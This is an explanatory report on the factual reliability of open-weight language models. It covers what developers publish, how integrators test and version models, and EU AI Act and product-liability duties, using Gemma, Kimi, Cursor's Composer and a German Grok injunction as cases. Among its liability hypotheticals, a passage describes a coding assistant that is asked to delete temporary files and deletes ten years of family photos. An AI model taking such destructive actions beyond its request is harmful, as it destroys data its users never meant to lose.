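A developer could publish five things with every set of weights, without disclosing training data or promising that the model is accurate.

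A developer that releases weights should publish the model's reliability results with and without search, which would help integrators avoid using it for questions it can't answer. The results should give the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers for several subjects, and the developer should repeat the test on any compressed version it publishes. Running 600 questions once with search and once without, at about 1,000 tokens per answer, would cost about $10 plus grading, assuming $3 per million tokens, $10 per thousand searches and one search per question in the search run. With 600 questions, each percentage could be off by up to about four points by chance. Developers can also choose questions their model answers well or train on public ones, so buyers would still need outside tests with private questions.

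Developers should publish **reference settings for hosts** in a machine-readable file, to address errors that appear only when someone else runs the model. The file should include the chat template, sampling settings and numerical precision, with some test prompts and the scores a correct set-up should get. On the Gemma 4 page on Hugging Face, for example, Google recommends a temperature of 1.0, but the sample request at the top uses 0.5, so a programmer who copies it will get different behaviour from what Google tested. Writing the file takes a small developer perhaps a day. A full test like Moonshot's takes 240 GPU-hours (15 hours on 16 GPUs), costing about $700 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

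Developers need a correction channel where people can report falsehoods that a model repeats and integrators can learn about them. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, and Starbuck says he first complained by tagging the company and its executives on X. A two-person team can't investigate hundreds of reports, but it can keep a public list of confirmed faults and leave the other reports open. The list shouldn't repeat accusations against real people. An entry such as "invents criminal allegations about politicians" gives integrators enough information to test for the problem.

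**Version notices** are for users who keep running a faulty version because they don't know about a better one. Each release needs its own identifier and a note of what changed, including any changes to the chat template. This takes almost no work, but reaching people who have already downloaded the model is harder. Users have to log in and accept a licence to get Gemma 3 from Google's Hugging Face page, which creates a possible list of accounts to notify, but the list wouldn't include anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

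An integrator needs to know the **support period**, which is how long the developer will fix faults and keep an official hosted copy for comparison. This is the most expensive commitment for a small developer, since one serious fault could require retraining. A developer that can't afford it could state a support period of zero, so that a bank using the model would at least know not to depend on future corrections.

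Closed models need version notices and support periods too. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A coding tool could therefore have started making different mistakes without any change to its own code. Google gave customers of Gemini 2.0 Flash more time, announcing the shutdown about three and a half months in advance.

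### What a developer can do after release

After publishing weights, a developer can still correct its documentation. If Google learned that Gemma tends to invent accusations, it could warn integrators and suggest a standing instruction telling the model to decline questions about crimes by named people unless a search result supports the answer. This requires no new weights, but it protects people only where integrators add the instruction.

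A developer can also train a new version. Removing one false claim probably wouldn't fix the fault, because a model that invents a story about Blackburn may be guessing rather than repeating something it learned. The developer would need to train it to abstain on such questions in general, then check that it hadn't started declining questions it could answer.

Changing hosted access is quicker. Google can add a filter to its own API, replace a model or switch it off. It appears to have ended its hosted Gemma 3 service soon after releasing Gemma 4. In *Gemma 3 discontinued*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the company had emailed notice of this less than a month after the new release. Others reported in *Gemma 3 API not working* that requests for the 12B model failed with a "not found" error. Other hosts make their own decisions, and NVIDIA, for example, marked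 its free hosted version of Gemma 3 27B as deprecated.

None of this removed the weights from circulation. In 2026 Google still offered Gemma 3 for download, and Hugging Face counted about 1.4 million downloads of the smallest version in a month. Other accounts had uploaded converted copies with Google's original model card, and those cards would stay the same if Google added a warning to its own. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by April 2026, and many of their makers may never check the original page again.

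Some people have good reasons to keep an old version. The user who complained about losing Gemma 3 had built a chat application that used it for quick replies because Gemma 4 responded more slowly. A company may have spent months testing its product with the old model. Both can keep running the published weights themselves and accept the known faults.

A licence gives the developer some legal control over weights it has released. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover models before Gemma 4, Google may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that it reasonably believes break the terms. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy. But a user who has obeyed the terms doesn't have to delete a model merely because it states falsehoods, and Google cannot disable a copy on an offline laptop. The terms also make users "solely responsible" for the model's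 output.

Google gave up most of this control with Gemma 4, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence gives people permanent permission to copy and change the model, and Google promoted it as giving them "complete control". Google would not be entitled to demand the copies back, even if the model had a serious fault.

A developer that finds a serious fault should be wary of deleting the official download page, because copies under other accounts would remain and new users would lose the one place where they could expect to find a warning. The developer could instead stop offering the faulty files and keep the page, with a description of the fault, a link to the corrected version and a way to identify affected copies. A file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, would identify exact copies even if someone had renamed them, but not compressed or fine-tuned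 versions, because changing the weights changes the checksum. Users of those versions would still depend on whoever made them to record the base model.

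## What should a company do before it builds an open model into a product?

A company should test an open model in the finished product, on the tasks the company will use it for, because neither the model's licence nor a hosting provider's contract is likely to guarantee correct output. Contracts for closed models rarely guarantee it either. EU law requires many developers to give information about their models to companies that build them into products, but it exempts developers of some open models. A company that further trains an open model extensively enough can also take on a developer's duties.

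### What licences and contracts promise

Under the MIT licence, a model comes "as is", with no warranty, and the developer accepts no liability for any damage. Apache 2.0, which Google chose for Gemma 4, has nearly the same effect. Users must decide whether the model suits their purpose. The developer is not liable unless it has accepted liability in writing or the law requires it, for example after gross negligence. Anyone who passes the model on may sell their own warranty.

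A custom licence, such as Google's terms for earlier Gemma models, usually adds restrictions without adding promises.

A host mainly sells computing, so its contract mostly covers the service. Business customers can often get an uptime promise, with credits on the next bill if the service fails. An integrator should ask the host to promise that its copy of the model will match the developer's published test results, which would do more for factual reliability.

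Closed developers also disclaim accuracy. In their standard business terms, Anthropic and OpenAI have told customers to check the output themselves and have limited their own total liability to roughly a year's fees. If an integrator paid $60,000 a year for a closed model and one of the model's errors cost it $2 million, it could recover at most about $60,000, and only if it had a valid claim despite the disclaimer.

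| | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Custom model licence | Typical host's contract | Typical closed API contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of accurate output | No | No | No | No |
| Promise of uptime | No | No | Often, for business customers | Often, for business customers |
| Defence against copyright claims over output | No | No | Sometimes | Usually, for business customers |
| Limit on what the supplier pays | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Often recent fees | Often recent fees |

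A company that uses a closed model therefore has recourse when the service goes down or someone sues over copyright, but very little when the model is wrong. Much of this recourse comes from the paid contract, and an integrator can also get one for an open model. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 under a commercial partnership. These contracts cover only the integrator and its supplier, and other people who are harmed may have their own claims.

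### Testing on the company's own tasks

An integrator building a coding assistant should first collect tasks like the ones its customers will set. Recently fixed bugs in its own projects are a good source because each has a known solution and often tests that the solution passed. Bugs newer than the model's training data are best, since their solutions can't be in that data. The integrator should also include questions about the library versions its customers use and some requests for packages that don't exist.

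A company should test the model with the same instructions, tools and host that the product will use. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US standards agency NIST advises against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also helps to save some test tasks for the end, because if the company keeps adjusting its instructions to suit the same tasks, the model will score better on those than on new ones.

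Some errors matter much more than others. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg recommend ranking them with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method from engineering. A team lists the ways a product could fail and scores each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The scores usually run from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies them. The scores in this table are invented.

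| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses an insecure encryption setting | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Installs an invented package that an attacker has registered | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Follows the manual for the wrong library version | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Calls a function that doesn't exist | 2 | 7 | 1 | 14 |

The most frequent error ranks last because it does little damage and the program fails as soon as it reaches the call. The multiplied scores are only a rough guide, since a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2.

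The company can then set an acceptable error rate, preferably before it sees the results. Let v be the average benefit of using the assistant for a task, h the average harm from an uncaught error, and c the share of errors that programmers and automatic checks catch. The assistant breaks even when its error rate is

e = v / (h × (1 − c))

If the benefit is $5, an uncaught error does $200 of harm and checks catch 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 12.5%. If the code runs a payment system and an uncaught error costs $10,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.25%. The company should set its limit well below the break-even rate and count losses to other people, such as the bank's customers, as part of the harm.

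The limit also determines how large the test must be. If a model makes no errors in n tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. It would need 24 tasks without an error to show that the rate is below 12.5%, and 1,200 to show that it is below 0.25%. If the model makes one error in the test, those numbers rise to about 38 and 1,900. These figures apply only if the test tasks resemble the ones customers will set.

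### Adding checks and fixing the version

If the model makes too many errors, the integrator can add retrieval. A coding assistant, for example, should get the manual for the library version the project uses. Hacker and Holweg describe a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated manual and endangers factory workers. Comparing the assistant's answers with that manual would not reveal the problem, because they would match. The integrator also has to check that the documents themselves are right. It should measure retrieval's effect in each programming language too, since retrieval made most models worse at naming JavaScript packages in Djire and colleagues' tests.

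The company should also give the model a way to decline to answer. For example, if a coding assistant can't find a function in the manual or the installed library, it can report that to the programmer instead of guessing. The company should then count how many answerable questions the model declines.

Besides looking up package names in the registry, the product can ask the programmer to approve any package new to the project, especially a recently registered one. A bank might allow only packages on its own approved list, but its programmers would then have to wait when they need a new one.

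Once these parts work, the integrator should lock the model version, numerical precision, chat template, sampling settings and host. If it uses a router, it should turn off automatic host selection or test every host the router might pick. It should then repeat the full test on this exact set-up, because the earlier results came from a slightly different product.

After launch, the company should test the product again whenever the model, host, instructions or tools change. A smaller monthly test can catch unannounced changes. The company should decide in advance what test result would make it return to the previous version, and keep that version available.

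Logs let the company trace an error to its source. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act will require organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Coding assistants don't normally count as high-risk, but six months is a sensible minimum for them too, because faulty code can run for a long time before anyone notices. Teichmann warns that logs can contain personal data. A coding assistant's logs may also contain passwords, so the company should remove these and limit who can read the rest.

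Finally, the integrator should tell users which languages and library versions it tested, how often the product was wrong, what faults it knows about and which base model it used. How it describes the product can also affect its legal duties. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises draft guidance on high-risk systems that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in May 2026. Under the draft, if a company presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. For instance, a coding assistant that also answers general questions could be used to rank job applicants, so its maker should exclude that use in the instructions and the advertising.

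EU standards offer integrators little help so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published just one of the standards planned under the Act. That standard covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems.

### What EU law requires of model developers

The AI Act calls a model's developer its provider. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of arithmetic. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's main duties:

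1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give integrators the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

None of these duties sets a minimum level of accuracy. The second is the most useful to an integrator worried about errors, because the provider must supply the information without being asked.

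The duties have applied since August 2025, but models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Integrators have a channel for complaints about providers that neglect their duties, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

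Open models can be exempt from the first, second and fifth duties. To qualify, a model must meet four conditions:

- Its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it.
- The provider doesn't charge for any of this, directly or indirectly.
- The weights, the model's architecture and information about its use are public.
- The model does not pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

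A licence for research use only would fail the first condition, as would one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Providers are allowed to require credit, so the duty to display Kimi K2.5's name is probably acceptable. But that duty applies only to very large products, and the guidelines don't discuss credit requirements that depend on size. Optional paid support doesn't rule out the exemption. The exemption is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require the provider to release its training code.

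The exemption removes the duty to inform integrators when they are least likely to have a contract that requires the developer to do so. The third condition partly makes up for this, because the public information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that published no limitations would risk losing the exemption, but the guidelines don't require developers to publish error rates.

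Integrators should also check whether a model's licence excludes use in the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out use there, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Mayer Brown's summary lists no change to the duties of general-purpose model providers. The new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern sexual imagery. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendment also clarified that the Commission's AI Office normally supervises a company that builds a product on its own model, with exceptions that include systems used by police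 and some financial institutions.

### Is Cursor a provider?

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission expects such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Composer 2 appears to be far above that threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the total computing power at about a quarter, as eWeek reported. The ratio of added to original computing power is therefore

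0.75 / 0.25 = 3

which is nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, a newsletter article. That gives a ratio of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7.

The calculation assumes that Cursor and the Commission count computing power in the same way. Unless a model poses systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing power that contributes directly to changing the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing power goes into having the model attempt tasks, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether this counts. But Composer 2 would exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of Cursor's added computing power counted. Robinson's figure could also be quite inaccurate without changing this conclusion, since the base model's share would have to be at least 75% for Composer 2 not to exceed the threshold.

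It also assumes that Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU and that the model is general-purpose. An early Commission proposal treated models that can only write code as too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg objected that code runs everything from hospitals to banks, so a coding model can affect just as many areas of life. The final guidelines count code as text and don't include coding models among their examples of excluded models, so Composer 2 probably qualifies.

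If Cursor is a provider, its duties cover only its own changes. It would have to document them, inform any company that builds Composer 2 into another product, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. The summary would provide new information, since Cursor did not disclose its additional training data for Composer 2.5. Cursor is based in San Francisco, so it would need a representative in the EU. It couldn't use the open-source exemption, because it doesn't release Composer's weights.

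Cursor could have further duties if its models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For this purpose, the base model's training counts towards the total. Digital Applied reports that Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, which gives

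6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2.5 would then be below the threshold. Composer 2, with four times as much, would be slightly above it at 1.2 × 10²⁵, and Composer 2.5 would reach about 2 × 10²⁵.

Cursor would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It could also argue that its model is not advanced enough to pose such risks. The estimate for Composer 2 is too close to the threshold to show whether the model crosses it, because the Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in such figures. The token count comes from a marketing company and may leave out some of Moonshot's training, in which case the true totals would be higher.

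The guidelines aren't legally binding. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Is computing power a good measure of responsibility?

Computing power is easy to measure, and a clear threshold lets most companies see quickly that they are not providers. The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability and expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

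However, the threshold is a poor measure of how much a change affects reliability. Suppose a company takes a model trained on 2 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 5 million. The fine-tuning uses about 1/400,000 of the original computing power, so the company could do over 130,000 times as much training before reaching the threshold. Yet a modest fine-tune can greatly change a model's reliability, as it did in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek Coder. A new instruction to always give an answer, which requires no training, might also cause many errors.

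The threshold can also miss changes that add up as several companies modify a model in turn. If five companies each add 30% of the computing power used to train the original model, the final model has been trained with two and a half times as much as the original, though no company added more than a third.

Hacker and Holweg compare three ways to decide who becomes a provider. The strictest would treat every fine-tune as significant unless the company's tests show that the risks haven't changed. This fits the evidence that small changes can have large effects, but many companies couldn't afford the tests. The Commission proposed the second, which uses only a threshold for computing power. Hacker and Holweg prefer the third, which keeps the threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it either passed the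 threshold or found a major new risk.

In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about criminal accusations, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a similar crime. The fine-tuning might take very little computing power, but a review of the data would have revealed the danger. Training on ordinary industrial data would usually pass the review. They would also rarely treat a company as a provider for using retrieval, since negligence law already gives it a reason to choose the right documents.

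This test suits factual errors better, but it is harder to apply. A company that reviews its own fine-tune has an incentive to find no major risk, and two honest reviewers could disagree about what "major" means. A coding assistant that became slightly worse at recalling function names would probably pass, even if the extra errors wasted a lot of users' time in total.

Becoming a provider might not reduce these errors much anyway. A fine-tuner that publishes a summary of its training data and adopts a copyright policy can still sell a model that invents software packages. Unless the model poses systemic risk, a provider must document any tests it runs but doesn't have to run any. A rule aimed at errors could instead require any company that changes a model to compare the model's error rates before and after the change, however little computing power the change took.

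### Can a small company test enough?

A five-person company can't test a model as thoroughly as its developer can, because it has less money and expertise and can't examine the original training data. It also seems wasteful for a thousand integrators to look for the same fault. Hacker and Holweg make this argument themselves when they defend duties for developers, who can often fix a problem at the source for less than it would cost everyone else to work around it.

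The developer doesn't know which libraries an integrator's customers use, whether the product installs packages automatically, or whether the code the model generates will run a game or a payment system. Hacker and Holweg therefore divide the testing. The developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results, and the company that adapts the model tests the finished product in its intended setting. An integrator that can rely on the developer's results doesn't need to measure the model's general knowledge again.

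The remaining work depends on how much harm an error could do. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, the 24 tasks in the earlier example take two hours, and the 1,200 tasks for the payment system take 100 hours. Automatic tests can save time by catching errors that stop the code from working, but a person may still have to look for insecure settings. Small companies could also share their results. Hacker and Holweg propose a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and simpler compliance rules for small firms. These firms would still be liable for harm.

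A company that can't spend 100 hours on checking can sell a more limited product. Its assistant could suggest code without running it, leave package installation to the programmer, or support only the two languages the company has tested. If the company still wants to sell the assistant for payment systems, its customers will end up doing the testing, and they should know that before they buy.

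## Who is liable in the European Union when a model's error causes harm?

If a model's error injures someone in the EU, or destroys their property or private data, the company that sold the finished product can be liable even if it was careful. The model's developer can be liable too, probably even if it gave the weights away, as long as it did so as part of its business. A business whose only loss is financial has to rely on its contracts or on national law. German courts have also treated false statements by companies' chatbots as the companies' own and ordered the companies to stop making them.

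### Strict liability and the new directive

Under ordinary fault-based law, an injured person has to prove that a company was careless, for instance that it skipped tests a sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, the person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The company can't avoid liability by showing that it tested the product carefully.

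The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules and expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. The original text excluded 9 December itself by saying "after 9 December", and the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

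That date is harder to apply to software than to physical goods. If an update changes a product substantially, the directive treats the result as a new product from the day of the update. A coding assistant launched in March 2026 could therefore come under the new rules when its maker switches to a different base model. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model published in 2025 but downloaded in 2027, because the directive doesn't specify whether each download is a separate product.

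A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. Courts will apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The new national laws should be similar, since the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except on a few points.

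### When is a model a defective product?

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so offering a closed model through an API rather than as a download does not take it outside the directive. It is less certain whether weights alone count as a product, since they do nothing until a program runs them. But once a company builds them into a product, they are probably a component, which the directive defines as "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

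EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old rules by a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue the same about a wrong drug dose. The injured person would reply that the defective product is the software that generated the dose. No court has yet decided between these views under the new directive. The developer's argument is weaker when the output is code that controls a machine, because the code causes damage when it runs, without a reader having to act on it.

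A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A coding assistant that keeps calling functions that don't exist is a poor product, but it isn't defective in this sense unless its mistakes endanger someone.

Courts must consider how the company presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe, so small print about possible mistakes won't protect a company. Google's statement that it never intended Gemma for consumers would also carry limited weight if consumers were likely to use it.

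The directive adds that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. An injured person therefore can't win a claim only by showing that a closed model would have made fewer errors than the open one in the product, though they could still use the comparison as evidence of how much safety people can expect.

### Which companies are liable?

Under the directive, a product's manufacturer is the company that makes it or puts its own name on it. When a product is built on someone else's model, the manufacturer is usually the integrator, which is liable for defects in every component it built in, including the model. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the product defective.

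The injured person can claim the full amount from either the developer or the integrator. The integrator may therefore have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the developer under national law. If the developer is bankrupt or cannot be pursued, the integrator bears the whole loss.

The "as is" clause in an MIT licence doesn't affect the injured person, because the directive bars companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract. The clause might affect how the companies divide the compensation between them. The directive lets a small software maker and an integrator agree that the integrator won't recover anything from the software maker, but it leaves most other questions about recovery to national law. To count as small, a company must have fewer than 50 staff and meet other conditions, so a laboratory that trains trillion-weight models is unlikely to qualify.

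A developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. For example, if an integrator tells a model never to admit uncertainty, the developer can argue that the instruction caused the dangerous answer.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many are, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This could include a representative appointed under the AI Act, though the directive's explanatory notes give product safety law as their example. Developers of some open models don't have to appoint a representative, so a person injured by such a model may have nobody in the EU to sue except the integrator.

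The directive doesn't mention companies that host models. A host that only runs an unaltered copy has a good argument that it made nothing. If a host compresses the weights and the compressed version is dangerous, the host looks more like the maker of a component.

### Fine-tuning and updates

A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no test for substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. The test in the AI Act guidelines is based mainly on how much computing power a fine-tuner used, but under these liability rules a few hours of training could be enough to make the fine-tuner a manufacturer.

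Developers of open models expect people to fine-tune them, and a developer that covered fine-tuning in its risk assessment could have foreseen the change. The fine-tuner might then not count as a modifier. This would rarely protect the fine-tuner from liability, since a company that sells the fine-tuned model under its own name is a manufacturer anyway. Cursor, for instance, could hardly avoid being the manufacturer of Composer 2.

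A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't affect. For example, a company that replaced a car's brakes could show that the defect was in the airbag. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so a fine-tuner would probably have to show that the base model makes the same error just as often.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if they still control the product, as the developer of a closed model plainly does, and the defect comes from a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

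Under the directive, a manufacturer also keeps control of a product if it can supply updates. A developer of open weights can supply them but can't make anyone install them. According to the European Union's explanatory notes, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for missing security updates if it can't control their supply or installation, such as when an owner ignores one. Open developers therefore probably have less liability for problems that arise after release. Most factual errors don't arise after release, however, because tendencies such as inventing drug doses are usually in the weights from the start.

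A manufacturer can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is hard to use for hallucination in general, because the problem is widely known. A developer might still raise it for a failure that appears only with one combination of words. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Within that limit, an injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. If an integrator has kept secret which base model it uses, the three-year period for suing that model's developer may not have started.

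### Getting the evidence

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is on a company's servers. Under the directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile from its records. Judges must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a file. Companies can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

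Courts must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In complex cases, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the cause, even with the company's disclosures. The court then presumes whichever of these the claimant can show is likely. The explanatory notes give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

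Suppose an assistant has given a dangerous instruction and the integrator's logs show which model version wrote it. The injured person can ask for the logs, and if the integrator withholds them, the court will presume a defect. But the integrator only has to disclose evidence it has, so this presumption doesn't apply if it never kept logs. A separate presumption applies if the law required the product to keep logs, but most coding assistants aren't covered by such a requirement. An integrator that keeps careful records could therefore be worse off in court than one that keeps none, unless the judge applies the presumption for complex cases.

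The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. A person who sues only the integrator may therefore be unable to get the developer's records. If the model is open, the person's expert can at least download and test the weights.

### Does the open-source exclusion cover open models?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who fine-tunes a model as a hobby and posts it on Hugging Face isn't liable under it. A non-profit organisation that releases an open-source model usually isn't liable either.

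If a company builds the student's model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects, and the student owes the victim nothing under the directive. The company might have a claim against the student under national law, but the licence probably excludes it and the student probably couldn't pay.

It is unsettled whether open weights from a commercial laboratory qualify. The software must first be free and open source, which the European Union describes as software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Most open models come without their training code. A court might accept the weights as the nearest equivalent, since people modify a model by changing its weights, or it might conclude that a file of numbers isn't source code. Restrictions on use, as in Google's terms for earlier Gemma models, make it harder to argue that a model is free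 and open source, but Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions.

The second condition, supply outside a commercial activity, is probably the harder one for a laboratory to meet. But under the explanatory notes, putting software on an open repository does not normally count as supplying it to the market. The notes' examples of commercial supply are software provided for a price or in exchange for personal data, and a laboratory might ask for neither.

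However, under the directive, supply can be commercial even when it is free. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and also sells access to Kimi, so the free release advertises the paid service. A developer that makes people log in before downloading, then uses their details for marketing, would have an even weaker claim to the exclusion. A court would probably treat most releases by commercial laboratories as commercial, but the directive doesn't address this situation directly. The exclusion clearly doesn't cover a deal in which a laboratory licenses its model to a company for a fee.

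A developer that qualifies for the AI Act's separate open-source exemption can still be liable for a defective model.

### Three cases

Suppose a company sells a smart boiler with a voice assistant built on an open model. A resident asks for a warmer bath, the assistant confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, and the water comes out at 70°C and badly scalds the resident. The boiler company is liable for medical costs and lost income, and for pain and suffering where national law compensates it. The model's developer could also be liable as the maker of a component, but it would argue that the defect was in the boiler's design, because no boiler should let an assistant set a scalding temperature.

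The developer is less likely to be liable if the assistant isn't part of the boiler. Suppose a programmer at the boiler company used a coding assistant to write the control software, and the assistant made the same mistake. The boiler company is still liable, because the faulty code is part of its product. But the coding assistant is a tool used to make the boiler, like a drill in a factory, and not a component of it. The resident could argue that the assistant was a defective product and caused the injury indirectly. The assistant's developer would reply that people expect programmers to test code that controls boiling water. The directive doesn't settle this, and the resident has little reason to pursue the developer unless the boiler company can't pay.

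The new directive covers the destruction of private data. If someone asks a coding assistant to delete temporary files from a hobby project and it deletes ten years of family photos, they can claim the cost of recovering the photos, say €600. If they can restore the photos from a backup for free, they have no loss that the directive compensates. Compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.

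People cannot claim compensation for files that they also used for work, even occasionally. This is stricter than the rule for physical property, which excludes only things used exclusively for work. If an AI assistant ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and watching films, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

The result is similar if the assistant installs a package whose name it invented and an attacker registered, and malware in the package wipes the disk. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability for a defective product, but the user's carelessness can, for example if they ignored an update that would have blocked the package.

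If a coding assistant misplaces a decimal point in an online shop's discount rule, the shop might sell its stock at a tenth of the price and lose €200,000. If the shop is a company, it can't claim compensation under the directive, because only people can. A sole trader couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

The shop will probably recover little under its contract or licence, so it would have to rely on national fault law, which varies. In Germany, the general rule on negligence protects interests such as health and property but usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. French law can in principle compensate any loss caused by someone's fault. The developer could therefore owe a large sum in France for an error that would cost it nothing in Germany. In both countries, the shop would have to explain why it didn't check its prices.

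| Loss | Covered by the directive? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | National fault law |
| A person's property, unless used only for work | Yes | Contract, national fault law |
| Property used only for work | No | Contract, national fault law |
| Private data destroyed or corrupted | Yes | Contract |
| Data used partly or wholly for work | No | Contract |
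| Personal data leaked | No | Data protection law |
| Money alone | No | Contract, fault law in some countries |
| Damage to reputation | No | National law on false statements |

### False statements by chatbots

German courts have dealt with several false statements by chatbots under national law. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on X, listed the German campaign organisation Campact among organisations that relied heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any and went to court. In *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg) granted a preliminary injunction that forbids xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. xAI had the chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court treated it as false.

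The court in effect treated the operator, xAI, as the speaker, holding that it had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. The court also did not think readers would discount a post because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, which would lead people to trust them more. The order is a modest precedent because it is only a few paragraphs long and was issued without a hearing.

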